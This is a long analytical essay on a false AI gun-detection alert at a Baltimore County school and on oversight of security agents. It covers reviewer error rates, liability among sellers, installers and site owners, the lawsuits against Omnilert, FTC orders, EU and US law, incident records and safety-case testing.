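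Fewer recipients would mean fewer chances for this mistake, but someone at the school may know things that the central reviewers don't. A principal might recognise the student or see him from a window. The principal at Kenwood also tried to contact safety staff, and a phone line that someone always answers might have prevented the response.

The claim about a gun also grew more certain as people passed it on, without any new evidence. Omnilert's software had flagged a possible weapon. By the time the first officer arrived, this had become a report of a person "with a weapon", and it omitted that three people had already rejected the alert. If the students are right about the screenshot, the rejection was missing because a screenshot doesn't change when someone cancels the alert it came from.

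The precinct sent officers even though parts of the police department already had the correct information. One of the three people who cancelled the alert was a police representative, and ten of the original recipients worked for the department. The inspector general also found that the district loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. From then on, someone at the district who spotted the mistake would have had to persuade the police to stop.

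The inspector general found no racial bias in the software, which analyzes moving objects and not a person's race. But excluding race from the software's inputs doesn't show that false alerts are equally common for students of every race, or whether race affected how people acted on the alert. Allen's grandfather told The Banner that he doubted the principal would have called the police if the students had been white.

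### Making a cancellation hold

The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, train executive staff and police twice a year, and have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained administrators and police in November 2025. It has also told administrators to take concerns directly to the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools.

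Training was certainly weak before the incident. Investigators heard that principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but nobody produced attendance logs to confirm it, and there was no individual training. Still, training is probably the least dependable of these remedies, because a principal has to remember a procedure, perhaps months later, while looking at what may be a picture of an armed student. A councilman who used to be a fire chief told The Banner that really bad events have "multiple failure points", and most of those at Kenwood were in how people passed information to each other.

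The app could keep one live record for each event, so that every link leads to the current status. The word "cancelled", with the time and the reviewers' names, should stay across the picture at any zoom level. The software could phone anyone who opens an alert after it has been cancelled. The police dispatcher also needs access to the live record, because someone may call after seeing only a screenshot, without opening the app. With that access, the dispatcher could have found the three reviewers' decision to cancel before sending anyone to Kenwood.

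In its statement about the lawsuit, Omnilert said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". That is too strict as a general rule, because reviewers can cancel an alert about a real gun. A principal who sees a pistol through the window should call the police whatever the app shows. A better rule would depend on whether the person has new evidence. Someone who has only the picture the reviewers rejected should call the reviewers.

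### What carries over to a generative agent

The system at Kenwood was a detector with human reviewers, not a generative agent. It flagged the bag but didn't write an explanation, choose a response or contact the police by itself. People made every decision after the flag, so the case doesn't show what happens when an agent acts alone.

The same problem with cancellations applies to agents, except that the agent must now act on the cancellation too. If a reviewer at the dealership recognises the man among the trucks as a customer and cancels the event, the agent has to stop its increasingly stern warnings. It also mustn't open a new event 30 seconds later, when the tracker loses the man behind a truck and finds him again. But if he takes out a crowbar, the cancellation should no longer apply. One solution is to store the reviewer's reason, such as "customer looking for his truck", and have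 the agent return the event to the reviewer when something contradicts it.

Software can check the status of an event before every action, and it won't overlook a text message as a busy principal might. But a generative agent can also make a false claim more convincing. A VLM might describe the Kenwood image as "a male holding a pistol at his hip", and an officer would need to see the picture to notice that the pistol is a bag of crisps.

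### Automation bias, fatigue and haste

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when better evidence is available. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated it with a simulated flight task in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Some participants had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had only the instruments. When the aid missed an event, participants with the aid responded correctly about 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. Those with the aid also often followed its wrong advice when the instruments contradicted it.

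An operator who relies on a security agent and no longer watches the screens will miss a thief the agent doesn't report, and may approve a bad alert because the agent raised it. Automation bias may have influenced the Omnilert employee who forwarded the picture of Allen, but the picture might also have fooled someone who had never heard of the software. The district's reviewers rejected the same alert, so people don't always defer to the software. A monitoring centre could hide the software's confidence, such as the 90 percent alleged at Kenwood, until the reviewer has written down what the object looks like. This would only partly help, because the reviewer would still know that the software had flagged something.

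Haste makes it harder to correct a false claim, and the officers who arrive at the scene have the least time. In *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2020), Taylor tested 306 police officers in a simulator, where a man took a phone out of his pocket. Of the officers told by the dispatcher that he appeared to have a gun, 62 percent shot him, compared with 28 percent of those told nothing about an object and 6 percent of those told he had a phone. A monitoring centre therefore can't count on the officers to catch its mistake, because the mistake changes what they expect to see.

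Reviewers can also reject real threats because they rarely see them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools. When only 1 percent did, they missed 30 percent. Fewer than 1 percent of the alerts that reach Baltimore County's reviewers require the police, so real guns are at least as rare for them as tools were in the 1 percent condition. The reviewers' task is easier in one respect, because the software shows them where to look, and they may also have more training than the volunteers did.

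People learn how often an alarm is right. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, found that most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If only 1 percent of alerts were real, an operator who did the same would ignore nearly all of them.

Reviewers can also miss more when they watch for long periods. In experiments Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. A supervisor who watches an agent behave correctly all night has a similar job. Shorter shifts help, and so does adding staged threats to the queue, as airports do with X-ray screeners, because reviewers then see threats more often.

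Automation bias and the rarity of threats push reviewers in opposite directions, but the two don't simply cancel out. The earlier example of an armed dispatch, with losses of 500 for a wrong dispatch, 1,000 for a missed threat and 10 for a review, assumed a reviewer who never made a mistake. If p is the chance of a threat, a is the share of false alerts that the reviewer approves, and m is the share of real ones that the reviewer rejects, the expected loss is

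10 + (1 − p) × a × 500 + p × m × 1,000

For an event with a 5 percent chance of being a real threat, the formula gives these results:

| Decision | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Never send officers, without a review | 50 |
| Perfect reviewer | 10 |
| Reviewer approves 2% of false alerts and rejects 10% of real ones | 24.5 |
| Reviewer approves 5% of false alerts and rejects 30% of real ones | 48.8 |
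| Reviewer approves half of false alerts and rejects no real ones | 247.5 |

The reviewer in the fourth row makes the right decision about 94 percent of the time, but is hardly better than a rule of never sending officers. The reviewer in the last row does five times as much harm as that rule. A buyer who knows only that a person reviews each alert can't tell which row describes the product.

### Does human review make weak systems look safe?

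Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human review can do harm. He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them, partly because of automation bias and partly because they are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. He also argues that the policies legitimise faulty systems, because an agency can adopt an algorithm that nobody would trust on its own by promising that a person will check it. If something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on that person instead of the officials who chose the system and the company that built it.

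Some of the statements after Kenwood fit this pattern. Omnilert told CNN that "the process functioned as intended" and that its purpose was "rapid human verification", ABC7 reports. The superintendent also defended the system, telling CBS News that a person has to verify a threat before the police respond. In fact, the police had responded to a threat that the district's reviewers had rejected. Omnilert's defense relied on the people who check its alerts, but the company had sold the system partly on its speed, promising a "near-instant response at the first sight of a gun" when it announced its agreement with the district.

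But there is good evidence that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline where staff used a computer-generated risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault made the software show some wrong scores, and staff were less likely to follow its recommendation in those cases, even though they didn't know about the fault. They had the caller's account and other records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit. A reviewer who gets one cropped image and a few seconds has much less information to check against.

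Baltimore County's experience also partly supports human review. Reviewers stopped nearly all of the software's flags before they reached the police, including the one at Kenwood. However, nobody has measured how many real guns the reviewers would dismiss.

This evidence counters the claim that human review is useless, but Green's position is narrower. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and give the public a chance to reject the plan before they adopt it. The hotline study is the kind of evidence he asks for. The seller of a security agent could supply a and m, measured on the site's own alerts with the reviewers' usual workload. If the seller can't provide them, the promise of a human in the loop shouldn't persuade anyone to accept a detector they would otherwise reject. Green wrote about governments, so his case for public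 approval applies to a school district but not to a car dealership, although the people the dealership's agent watches also have no say in its use.

### Matching the oversight to the response

A person can approve an action beforehand, interrupt it, or review it afterwards. Which of these can work depends largely on how long the action takes and whether anyone can reverse it.

| Form of oversight | Three-second spoken warning | Armed dispatch |
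|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Delays every warning, including the useful ones | Can prevent the harm, at the cost of some delay |
| Power to interrupt | Too slow for the first warning, but can stop the next one | Works until officers arrive, if the message reaches them |
| Review afterwards | Finds bad rules and repeated mistakes | Too late for the person who faced the guns |

As the earlier comparison of losses suggested, requiring a person to approve each warning usually does more harm than good. If a reviewer takes a minute, a man who has tried four trucks in 40 seconds can try six more while the agent waits. The agent can instead give warnings without approval, and someone can review a sample of them the next day. A reviewer's ability to interrupt becomes useful if the man stays and the agent is about to speak more loudly or harshly.

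Interrupting an action works only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to deliver the decision < time until the harm

A three-second warning gives a reviewer almost no time to interrupt a response. At Kenwood, the police arrived 19 minutes after the alert, and the reviewers took about two of those minutes to notice the mistake and decide. That left plenty of time to interrupt the response, but their decision didn't reach the people who were about to act. The first officer arrived six minutes after the principal contacted the school resource officer and, if the students are right about the time of the dispatch, two minutes after the dispatch.

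An armed dispatch therefore needs approval first and a reliable way to call it off. Approval has to be quick, because even two minutes is a long time if the gun is real. The gunman at Antioch High School fired ten shots in 17 seconds. Reviewers should be on duty whenever the system is running, and anyone who sees a gun in person should be free to call the police without waiting for the reviewers.

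The site also needs to decide in advance what to do if no reviewer answers. For a possible gun in a school, it might notify the police anyway, but the message should state that a camera alert is the only evidence and that nobody has confirmed a weapon. A reviewer who does answer should approve the exact words the dispatcher will receive, because "possible object in hand, seen only on camera" prepares officers for a different encounter than "person with a gun".

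## Who is answerable when the agent causes harm

At least six parties would contribute to the harm if the agent at the dealership made its worst possible mistake about the man among the trucks. Suppose the connection to the key locker has failed, so the agent doesn't receive the record that a customer's code opened the locker at 2:04. The VLM misidentifies the phone in the man's hand as a pistol, and the software sends the police an electronic request reporting a threat to life, without anyone approving it. Officers arrive, point their guns at him, handcuff him, and hold him until someone finds his name on a service ticket.

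| Party | What it controlled | What it could have known | What it probably promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How it trained the VLM, and which uses its terms allow | How often the model misreads dark images | Very little, since such terms usually disclaim accuracy |
| Product seller | The threshold, and whether software may request police unaided | Error rates across all its customers | Whatever its advertising and contract claim |
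| Installer | Camera positions, lighting, the link to the key locker | That a failed link looked the same as an unused locker | A working system, and perhaps maintenance |
| Monitoring company | Reviewers' hours, and what the agent's account may do | How often its staff overrule the agent | To follow the site's instructions |
| Site owner | The response protocol, and the choice to run without approval | That customers collect trucks at night | To its customers, a safe place to collect them |
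| Police | Whether and how to stop the man | That the report came from software, if the request stated it | Nothing by contract, but the Constitution limits stops and searches |

The strongest case is against the seller and the site owner, because they let software summon armed officers without a person's approval. The seller could also have easily prevented this mistake by making the software report a broken locker link as "unknown". The case against the developer of a general-purpose model is weaker, unless the developer marketed the model for this use or knew that sellers relied on it for decisions it handled badly.

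### What the law asks of someone who calls the police

Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US case law, someone who instigates an unlawful arrest can be liable for false imprisonment, even if they don't make the arrest themselves. Someone who honestly gives the police information and lets them decide what to do usually isn't liable, even if the information turns out to be wrong.

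It fits software badly, because an agent has no honest belief to protect. The detained man would probably do better with a negligence claim, which would depend on whether the companies took reasonable care before letting software send such a message. Evidence about the model's performance in the dark would then matter a great deal.

The officers have to justify the stop themselves. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that an anonymous tip about a young man with a gun did not justify stopping and frisking him, because nothing showed that the tip was reliable. Unlike that tip, a camera alert can come with a picture. But if fewer than 1 percent of a system's alerts need the police, an officer who has not looked at the picture has little reason to trust the alert. The court left open whether officials could act on less evidence in places such as schools and airports, so the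 argument against a stop based on an unchecked alert is stronger at a car dealership than at a school like Kenwood.

Contracts determine who ultimately pays. Alarm companies commonly cap what a customer can recover from them, sometimes at a few hundred dollars, and may also require the customer to cover claims that other people bring against the company. The detained man signed no such contract, so he can generally sue for his full loss. The dealership may have agreed to pay the seller's share of it.

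### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how responsibility for a failure can fall on a person who had only limited control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone gives way in a crash to protect the driver, she argues, the person nearest the failure absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

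One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators took this to mean that the valve was closed and reduced the cooling water the reactor needed. They received much of the early blame, although the panel's design had made their mistake easy to make.

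At the dealership, the person in this position might be a monitoring operator who had ten seconds to stop the police request while four other events were waiting. The seller could truthfully say that a person was able to intervene.

The Kenwood High School principal who reported the cancelled alert is an obvious person to hold answerable, but she fits that role only in part. According to the complaint, as reported by IBTimes UK, the district had set up the system to notify administrators and police. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a summary of reporting by Ars Technica, states that the inspector general found she had received no training on Omnilert. The district's spokesperson first said that she had followed protocol, but clarified later that week that administrators should work directly with central security staff, according to The Banner's *Baltimore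 County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. Still, she chose to make the report, and the police came because of it.

Omnilert said its involvement ended once its system showed the alert as resolved, CBS News reports. The police told The Banner that officers had "responded appropriately and proportionally" to the information they had. Accepting both statements would leave the principal with nearly all the blame, but the students who sued do not accept them.

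### The two lawsuits against Omnilert

Omnilert is now being sued over a gun its system allegedly should have detected and over a bag of crisps the system flagged as a gun.

| | Antioch, Tennessee | Kenwood, Maryland |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 1 May 2026, Davidson County Circuit Court | 17 November 2026, Circuit Court for Baltimore County |
| Plaintiffs | Antonyous Henin, a student wounded in the shooting | The four students whom police detained |
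| Defendants | Omnilert and the installer, System Integrations | Omnilert, Baltimore County, its Board of Education, and individual school and police officials |
| Main grounds | Defective design, failure to warn, misrepresentation, negligence, breach of consumer protection law | Unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest, false imprisonment, negligence, gross negligence |
| Remedies sought | Compensation, triple damages from Omnilert, legal costs | Compensatory and punitive damages, and a conditional ban on using the system |
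| Status in November 2026 | No reported ruling | Omnilert reviewing the complaint; no reported ruling |

The Antioch complaint makes different claims against the seller and the installer, roughly matching what each company controlled. NewsChannel 5 reports that the complaint accuses Omnilert, the seller, of product liability, negligent misrepresentation and violations of the Tennessee Consumer Protection Act, and System Integrations, the installer, of negligence in installing, configuring, testing and maintaining the system. The school district, which bought the system under a $1 million contract, is not a defendant.

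Much of the case concerns advertising. The complaint quotes a claim that the product could detect firearms "before a shot is fired", and alleges that after the shooting Omnilert removed phrases such as "unparalleled reliability" from its website and added a warning about false alerts. According to NDTV, the complaint argues that these changes confirm Omnilert already knew of the limitations. The changes may help Henin less than his lawyers hope, because US courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a defendant's later improvements to prove fault. Allowing that would discourage companies from making improvements, though courts may admit such evidence for other purposes. Omnilert could argue that the new warning is such an improvement.

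Henin also has to connect the missing alert to his injury. He said in NewsChannel 5's *Antioch High shooting survivor sues AI gun detection companies* that the first shot hit him, so an alert could have protected him only if it came before the shooting began. That was impossible if, as Omnilert maintains, its cameras never had a view of the gun. He could still argue that the company should have warned the school about gaps in camera coverage, or that the installer should have closed them.

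In the Kenwood case, the plaintiffs' lawyers also divide the blame. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one of the organisations representing the students, alleges on its case page, *Omnilert*, that police stopped and searched them unlawfully, that school officials lacked adequate procedures, and that the company Omnilert provided its service negligently. In WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*, Lon Engel, another of their lawyers, also listed products liability among the issues. A negligence claim depends on how Omnilert's staff and managers behaved, while a products liability claim depends on whether the software was defective when the company supplied it.

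Omnilert's best defence is probably that, after the district cancelled the alert, other people made the decisions that led to the detention. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, told Eberhart (2026, *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*) that the students must prove a direct link between the product and the harm. But she added that what school officials and police did afterwards doesn't "necessarily erase" the company's own negligence. A court would probably ask whether Omnilert could have foreseen that someone would act on a cancelled alert. The inspector general found that enlarging the image on a phone could hide the cancellation, which supports the students on that point.

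That finding comes from an official investigation, but it doesn't establish that anyone is legally liable. The inspector general also found weaknesses in school procedures that let cancelled alerts reach the police as if they were active, according to Matthews. Most claims about what the officers knew are still allegations. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, one officer said "It's the Omnilert" after the searches found no weapon. If so, at least one officer knew that the report had started with software. Baltimore County's schools and police declined to comment on the suit, and Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that it would respond in court.

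Moving the alert threshold would only replace one kind of lawsuit with the other. If courts award far more for a missed shooting than for a wrongful detention, sellers will have a reason to lower the threshold and leave schools, police and students to deal with the extra false alerts. The Antioch complaint challenges what Omnilert promised and how the system was set up, and much of the Kenwood complaint concerns what happened after the false alert, so neither suit depends on claiming that a detector must be perfect. A seller could reduce its exposure to both kinds of suit by describing the product's limits honestly and making sure that a cancellation reaches everyone who might act on the alert.

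### What the Federal Trade Commission did about Rite Aid and Evolv

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without waiting for an injured person to sue. It has brought cases against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used a security system, and Evolv, a company that sold one.

Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to find people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. The FTC alleged in December 2023 that staff acting on false matches followed customers, searched them, accused them in front of others and called the police. In five days, the system produced more than 900 alerts for a single person in over 130 stores, from New York to Seattle. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy before using it, let staff add poor-quality images, failed to train employees about false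 matches and did not track how often they occurred. False matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas.

Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed to a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance. The order also required the company to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them. If it later used another automated biometric security system, it had to tell people when it enrolled them in a database, investigate their complaints, and stop using the system if it couldn't control the risks.

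The complaint against Evolv, filed in November 2024, alleges that the company made false claims about how well its scanners detected weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. The settlement bars Evolv from misrepresenting the scanners' accuracy, false alarm rate, speed and test results, among other things. Evolv also had to let certain schools cancel contracts they signed between April 2022 and June 2023. It paid no fine and did not admit wrongdoing.

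Both orders show other companies what the FTC may treat as unlawful, although they bind only the companies that agreed to them and neither is a court's finding that the allegations were true. After Evolv, a seller that advertises a 90 percent reduction in false alerts should have evidence for that number before publishing it. A dealership also can't safely assume that the seller alone is responsible for testing, because in Rite Aid the FTC expected the company using the system to check its accuracy and train its staff. The Rite Aid order concerns biometrics, but the alleged failures could just as easily occur with an agent that looks for trespassers.

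### What a SAFETY Act designation covers

Some sellers cite approval by the US Department of Homeland Security. ZeroEyes (2026) states that the department recognised its technology as "an effective anti-terrorism solution" and that it was the first AI gun detector to receive full SAFETY Act designation.

Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002 because it feared that lawsuits after a terrorist attack would deter companies from selling protective technology. A seller designated under the act must carry the amount of liability insurance set by the Department of Homeland Security, and victims can't recover more than that amount from the seller. If the required insurance is $25 million and an attack causes losses of $200 million, the seller owes at most $25 million. Victims have to sue in federal court and can't receive punitive damages. Under the department's regulations, they can sue only the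 seller over the technology, so the installer and the site owner are protected too. A further approval, called certification, gives the seller a defence that can defeat the claim entirely.

These protections apply only if the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an event was an act of terrorism as the law defines it. They would not protect a company sued over a false alarm like the one at Kenwood, where there was no attack. After a school shooting, they would depend on the Secretary's decision.

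The department considers whether a technology works, so a designation is some evidence in its favour. But it also considers factors unrelated to accuracy, such as whether the seller would withhold the product without protection from lawsuits. The review relies heavily on evidence from the applicant and doesn't produce published false-positive or miss rates that a school could use to compare products. Evolv, too, has advertised a SAFETY Act designation for its scanners, but the FTC still accused it of exaggerating what they could detect.

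### Which security agents the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation 2024/1689) classifies systems mainly by use, so whether a security agent is banned, high-risk or mostly outside the Act depends more on what it looks for than on how autonomously it acts.

| Use of the software | Status under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Building a face database by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or CCTV | Banned |
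| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Banned |
| Inferring emotions from biometric data at work or school | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Live face recognition in public places for law enforcement | Banned, with narrow exceptions |
| A private site's matching of passers-by against a face watchlist | High-risk |
| Confirming that a badge holder's face matches the badge | Not high-risk as biometrics |
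| Monitoring and evaluating employees' behaviour | High-risk |
| Dispatching emergency services or setting their priority | High-risk |
| Detecting trespassers or guns without biometrics, for a private owner | Usually not high-risk |

The bans in the table have applied since February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed here and 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of products with their own EU safety rules, such as some machinery. The later date could apply to a security robot. A system on the market before its date is generally exempt from the duties unless its maker later changes the design significantly, so a site could keep using an older agent for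 years.

Once the Act's duties apply, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that a person can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it (automation bias), override its output and stop it. The company using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. For face matching against a watchlist, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for public authorities. The system must also record events automatically, and both the provider and the company using it must keep any logs they control for at least six months. For face matching, the logs must show when the system ran, which database it used, which input led to the match and who checked the result.

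A buyer can also take on the seller's duties. If a site owner changes the purpose of an ordinary agent so that it becomes high-risk, the Act treats the owner as its provider. That could happen if a dealership used a trespass detector to rate how hard its mechanics work.

It is less clear how the Act classifies an agent that calls the police on its own. The high-risk list includes software "used to dispatch" emergency services, which most naturally describes a system in an emergency control room. An agent at a dealership only requests help, and a police dispatcher still decides whether to send anyone. But if the dispatcher's software accepted the agent's threat level and sent a police car automatically, the two systems together would be dispatching emergency services.

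### The gap, and how far data protection law fills it

An agent that watches a private car lot, doesn't recognise faces and leaves dispatch to people will usually fall outside the high-risk rules. In that case, the Act doesn't require its maker to measure its accuracy, keep logs or let a person override it, even if it orders people off the premises. But since August 2026, the Act has required makers of systems that talk directly to people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A loudspeaker voice designed to pass for a human guard's would probably break that rule. The Act exempts systems that the law authorises to detect crime, but a dealership would have to identify a law that authorises its system.

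The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, covers more of these agents, because video of an identifiable person is personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A single spoken warning probably isn't significant enough, but an automatic ban from a shopping centre or a police request that leads to a detention might be. Such a decision is allowed if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A stranger on a car lot has neither signed a contract nor given consent, so the owner would need a law that authorises the decision or a person who really makes it.

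Having a person click "approve" may not make a decision human. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, the threat level an agent assigns might count as an automated decision if operators nearly always follow it. No court appears to have applied this reasoning to a security agent, and the comparison is weaker where the police make their own assessment at the scene.

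The GDPR also helps an injured person when several parties are involved. Anyone who suffers damage from a violation, including distress, can claim compensation. If the site owner and the seller are both responsible for the same unlawful processing, the person can recover the whole amount from either one, and the two can then settle their shares. The developer of a general-purpose model may not be liable if it never handled the video.

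A new Product Liability Directive adds another route to compensation for harm from products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured person must show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. The directive covers physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. Someone who was humiliated but not injured when police handcuffed him in front of his neighbours would have to rely on other law.

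### State rules in the United States

The United States has no general federal law like the AI Act, and the state laws that apply most directly also concern biometrics. In Illinois, a company must give written notice and get a written release before it scans a person's face geometry. This makes a watchlist nearly impossible to run lawfully, because a suspected thief won't sign a release. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, and since 2024 repeated scans of the same person by the same method have counted as one violation. Texas also requires notice and consent, but only its attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Washington's 2017 biometrics law exempts systems that exist to prevent theft, so it leaves largely untouched a face-matching feature that can be a serious liability in Illinois.

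An agent without face recognition avoids all three laws. Laws on recording speech may still apply if it keeps what people say to it. Maryland and California, for example, generally require everyone in a private conversation to consent to a recording, although a shouted exchange with a loudspeaker on an open lot may not be private. City alarm rules also apply, and Seattle requires evidence before police respond.

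Another gap is that California's training rules for security guards have no equivalent for software that confronts trespassers. A newly licensed guard must complete 40 hours of training, including instruction on the power to arrest and the use of force. The AI Civil Rights Act, which the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law supports, would require companies to assess the civil rights risks of covered systems, but it is not yet law.

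### Records that would show who was responsible

None of these laws helps much if nobody can establish what happened. After the detention at the dealership, the owner might blame the model, while the seller blames the installer's broken link. An investigator would need at least these records to decide between them:

| Record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Original video from before, during and after the event, with the camera's number and digital signature | What the man did, and whether anyone altered the footage |
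| The exact frames the VLM received | Whether the picture was clear enough to judge |
| Badge, door and locker data, with "none" kept separate from "unknown" | Whether the agent treated a broken link as evidence |
| Versions of the model, prompt, threshold and response protocol, and who last changed them | Who set the rule that the agent applied |
| The model's full output, the tool call and the result of each software check | Why the request went out |
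| Each reviewer's name, decision and reason, and what was on the screen | Whether the reviewer had a real chance to stop it |
| Every message to police or staff, word for word, with times of sending, delivery and opening | What each person knew when they acted |

The records must use synchronised clocks. The reviewers at Kenwood cancelled the alert within two minutes, so a clock three minutes off could make the cancellation appear to come before the alert. Screenshots should show the event number and the time, because someone may forward them outside the system.

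The model's written explanation belongs in the file, but it may not give the real cause of the decision. An investigator also can't rely on running the model again, because it may produce a different output or its developer may have retired it. The original inputs and outputs are therefore more valuable than a summary written afterwards. The Monitoring Association's draft alarm-scoring standard lets centres keep a written description instead of video. This is too weak for an event that ends in a detention, because the description may contain the error in dispute.

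Common retention periods are also too short. The Kenwood students sued almost 13 months after the police detained them, and Henin sued more than 15 months after the shooting. A company that kept its records for only the minimum period, 12 months under the standard or six under the AI Act, could have deleted them before either case began. Maryland generally allows three years for a negligence claim, and longer for many children. Keeping all video that long would create a privacy problem, and the GDPR would usually forbid it. A site can delete ordinary footage within weeks but preserve the complete record of any event in which someone was hurt, detained or reported to the police.

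No single company will hold the full record of an incident. The seller may have the prompts, the monitoring company the reviewers' decisions, and the police the dispatch messages. A shared event number would let an investigator join these records. The purchase contract should also require each company to preserve its part as soon as it learns of a detention, and should prevent any company from editing the record alone. The detained person has no contract with the seller and may not know which company's software reported them, so the site owner should have to tell them which company it was.

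## Testing the agent before and after it is given control

Good records can show who was at fault after an agent harms someone, but the dealership has to decide beforehand what its agent may do without asking a person. A general claim that the product is safe, or 95 percent accurate, doesn't help with that decision, because a mistake that does little harm over a loudspeaker can be disastrous in a message to the police. The dealership needs a separate argument for letting the agent take each action on its own at each site.

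### An argument for spoken warnings in one car park

Makers of safety-critical systems typically have to give regulators an assurance case. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) defines this as a structured argument that a system meets its safety goals in the setting where it will operate. The argument divides a main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. A defeater is anything that weakens or invalidates one of the claims. Deliberately looking for defeaters helps counter confirmation bias, the habit of noticing only evidence that supports what one already believes.

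The dealership's main claim might be that, between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., the agent may play approved spoken warnings to people in the customer car park without a person's approval. The trials in this table are invented.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely warns people who have a reason to be there | 60 nights in which it chose warnings but didn't play them | The trial ran in winter, and more customers come late in summer |
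| It notices most people who try car doors | 60 staged attempts, none missed | The actors all stayed near one camera |
| A wrong warning does little harm | Approved wording that starts by offering help, and a volume limit | The software can write its own messages |
| It can't do anything worse than speak | Tests in which its account failed to open doors, close alarms or contact the police | An update adds a permission |
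| The site is no worse protected if the agent fails | Door sensors and the monitoring centre still work with the agent switched off | The owner cancels the monitoring contract to pay for the agent |

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) says that the people making a safety case can resolve a defeater by refuting it, or by accepting it and changing the system or the argument. If someone objects that the actors stayed near one camera, the dealership can repeat the trials at the far end of the lot. If the agent misses people there, the dealership must add a camera or limit the claim to the nearer rows. New defeaters can also appear after the agent starts work, so the dealership needs someone to investigate them.

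Suppose the owner will accept two wrong warnings a week. During the 60 nights, the agent chose a wrong warning eight times, or about once a week. At the 95 percent confidence level, the true rate could be as high as 1.7 a week, which is still within the owner's limit.

Suppose also that the agent never tried to request police during those 60 nights. That record can't rule out a rate of one wrongful request every 20 nights, or 18 a year. A dealership can't reasonably send armed officers to 18 innocent people a year, even if it can apologise for two unnecessary warnings a week.

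The staged attempts tested only whether the agent notices someone at a car door. A police request may also depend on whether the agent can distinguish a phone from a pistol and whether a cancellation reaches the dispatcher, which they did not test. The claim that a mistake does little harm doesn't hold for police requests, because no choice of wording can make an armed response harmless.

### How many clean trials are enough

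The figure of one wrongful request every 20 nights comes from a rule that medical researchers use when a study finds no cases of a side effect. If each independent trial fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95 percent bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The rule uses 3 because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples larger than 30 but warns that finding no harm doesn't show that a treatment is harmless. It also advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. Likewise, a record of no wrongful dispatches means little if nobody finds out whom the police stopped.

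| To show with 95% confidence | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misses fewer than 5% of threats | About 60 | 93 | 124 |
| It causes fewer than one wrongful dispatch per 10,000 events | About 30,000 | About 47,000 | About 63,000 |

The dealership should choose a column before the trials start. If it adds trials after each failure until the result looks good, the 95 percent figure no longer holds. If the agent misses the fortieth staged threat and the seller adjusts the software, the count starts again, because the first 39 results came from a different system.

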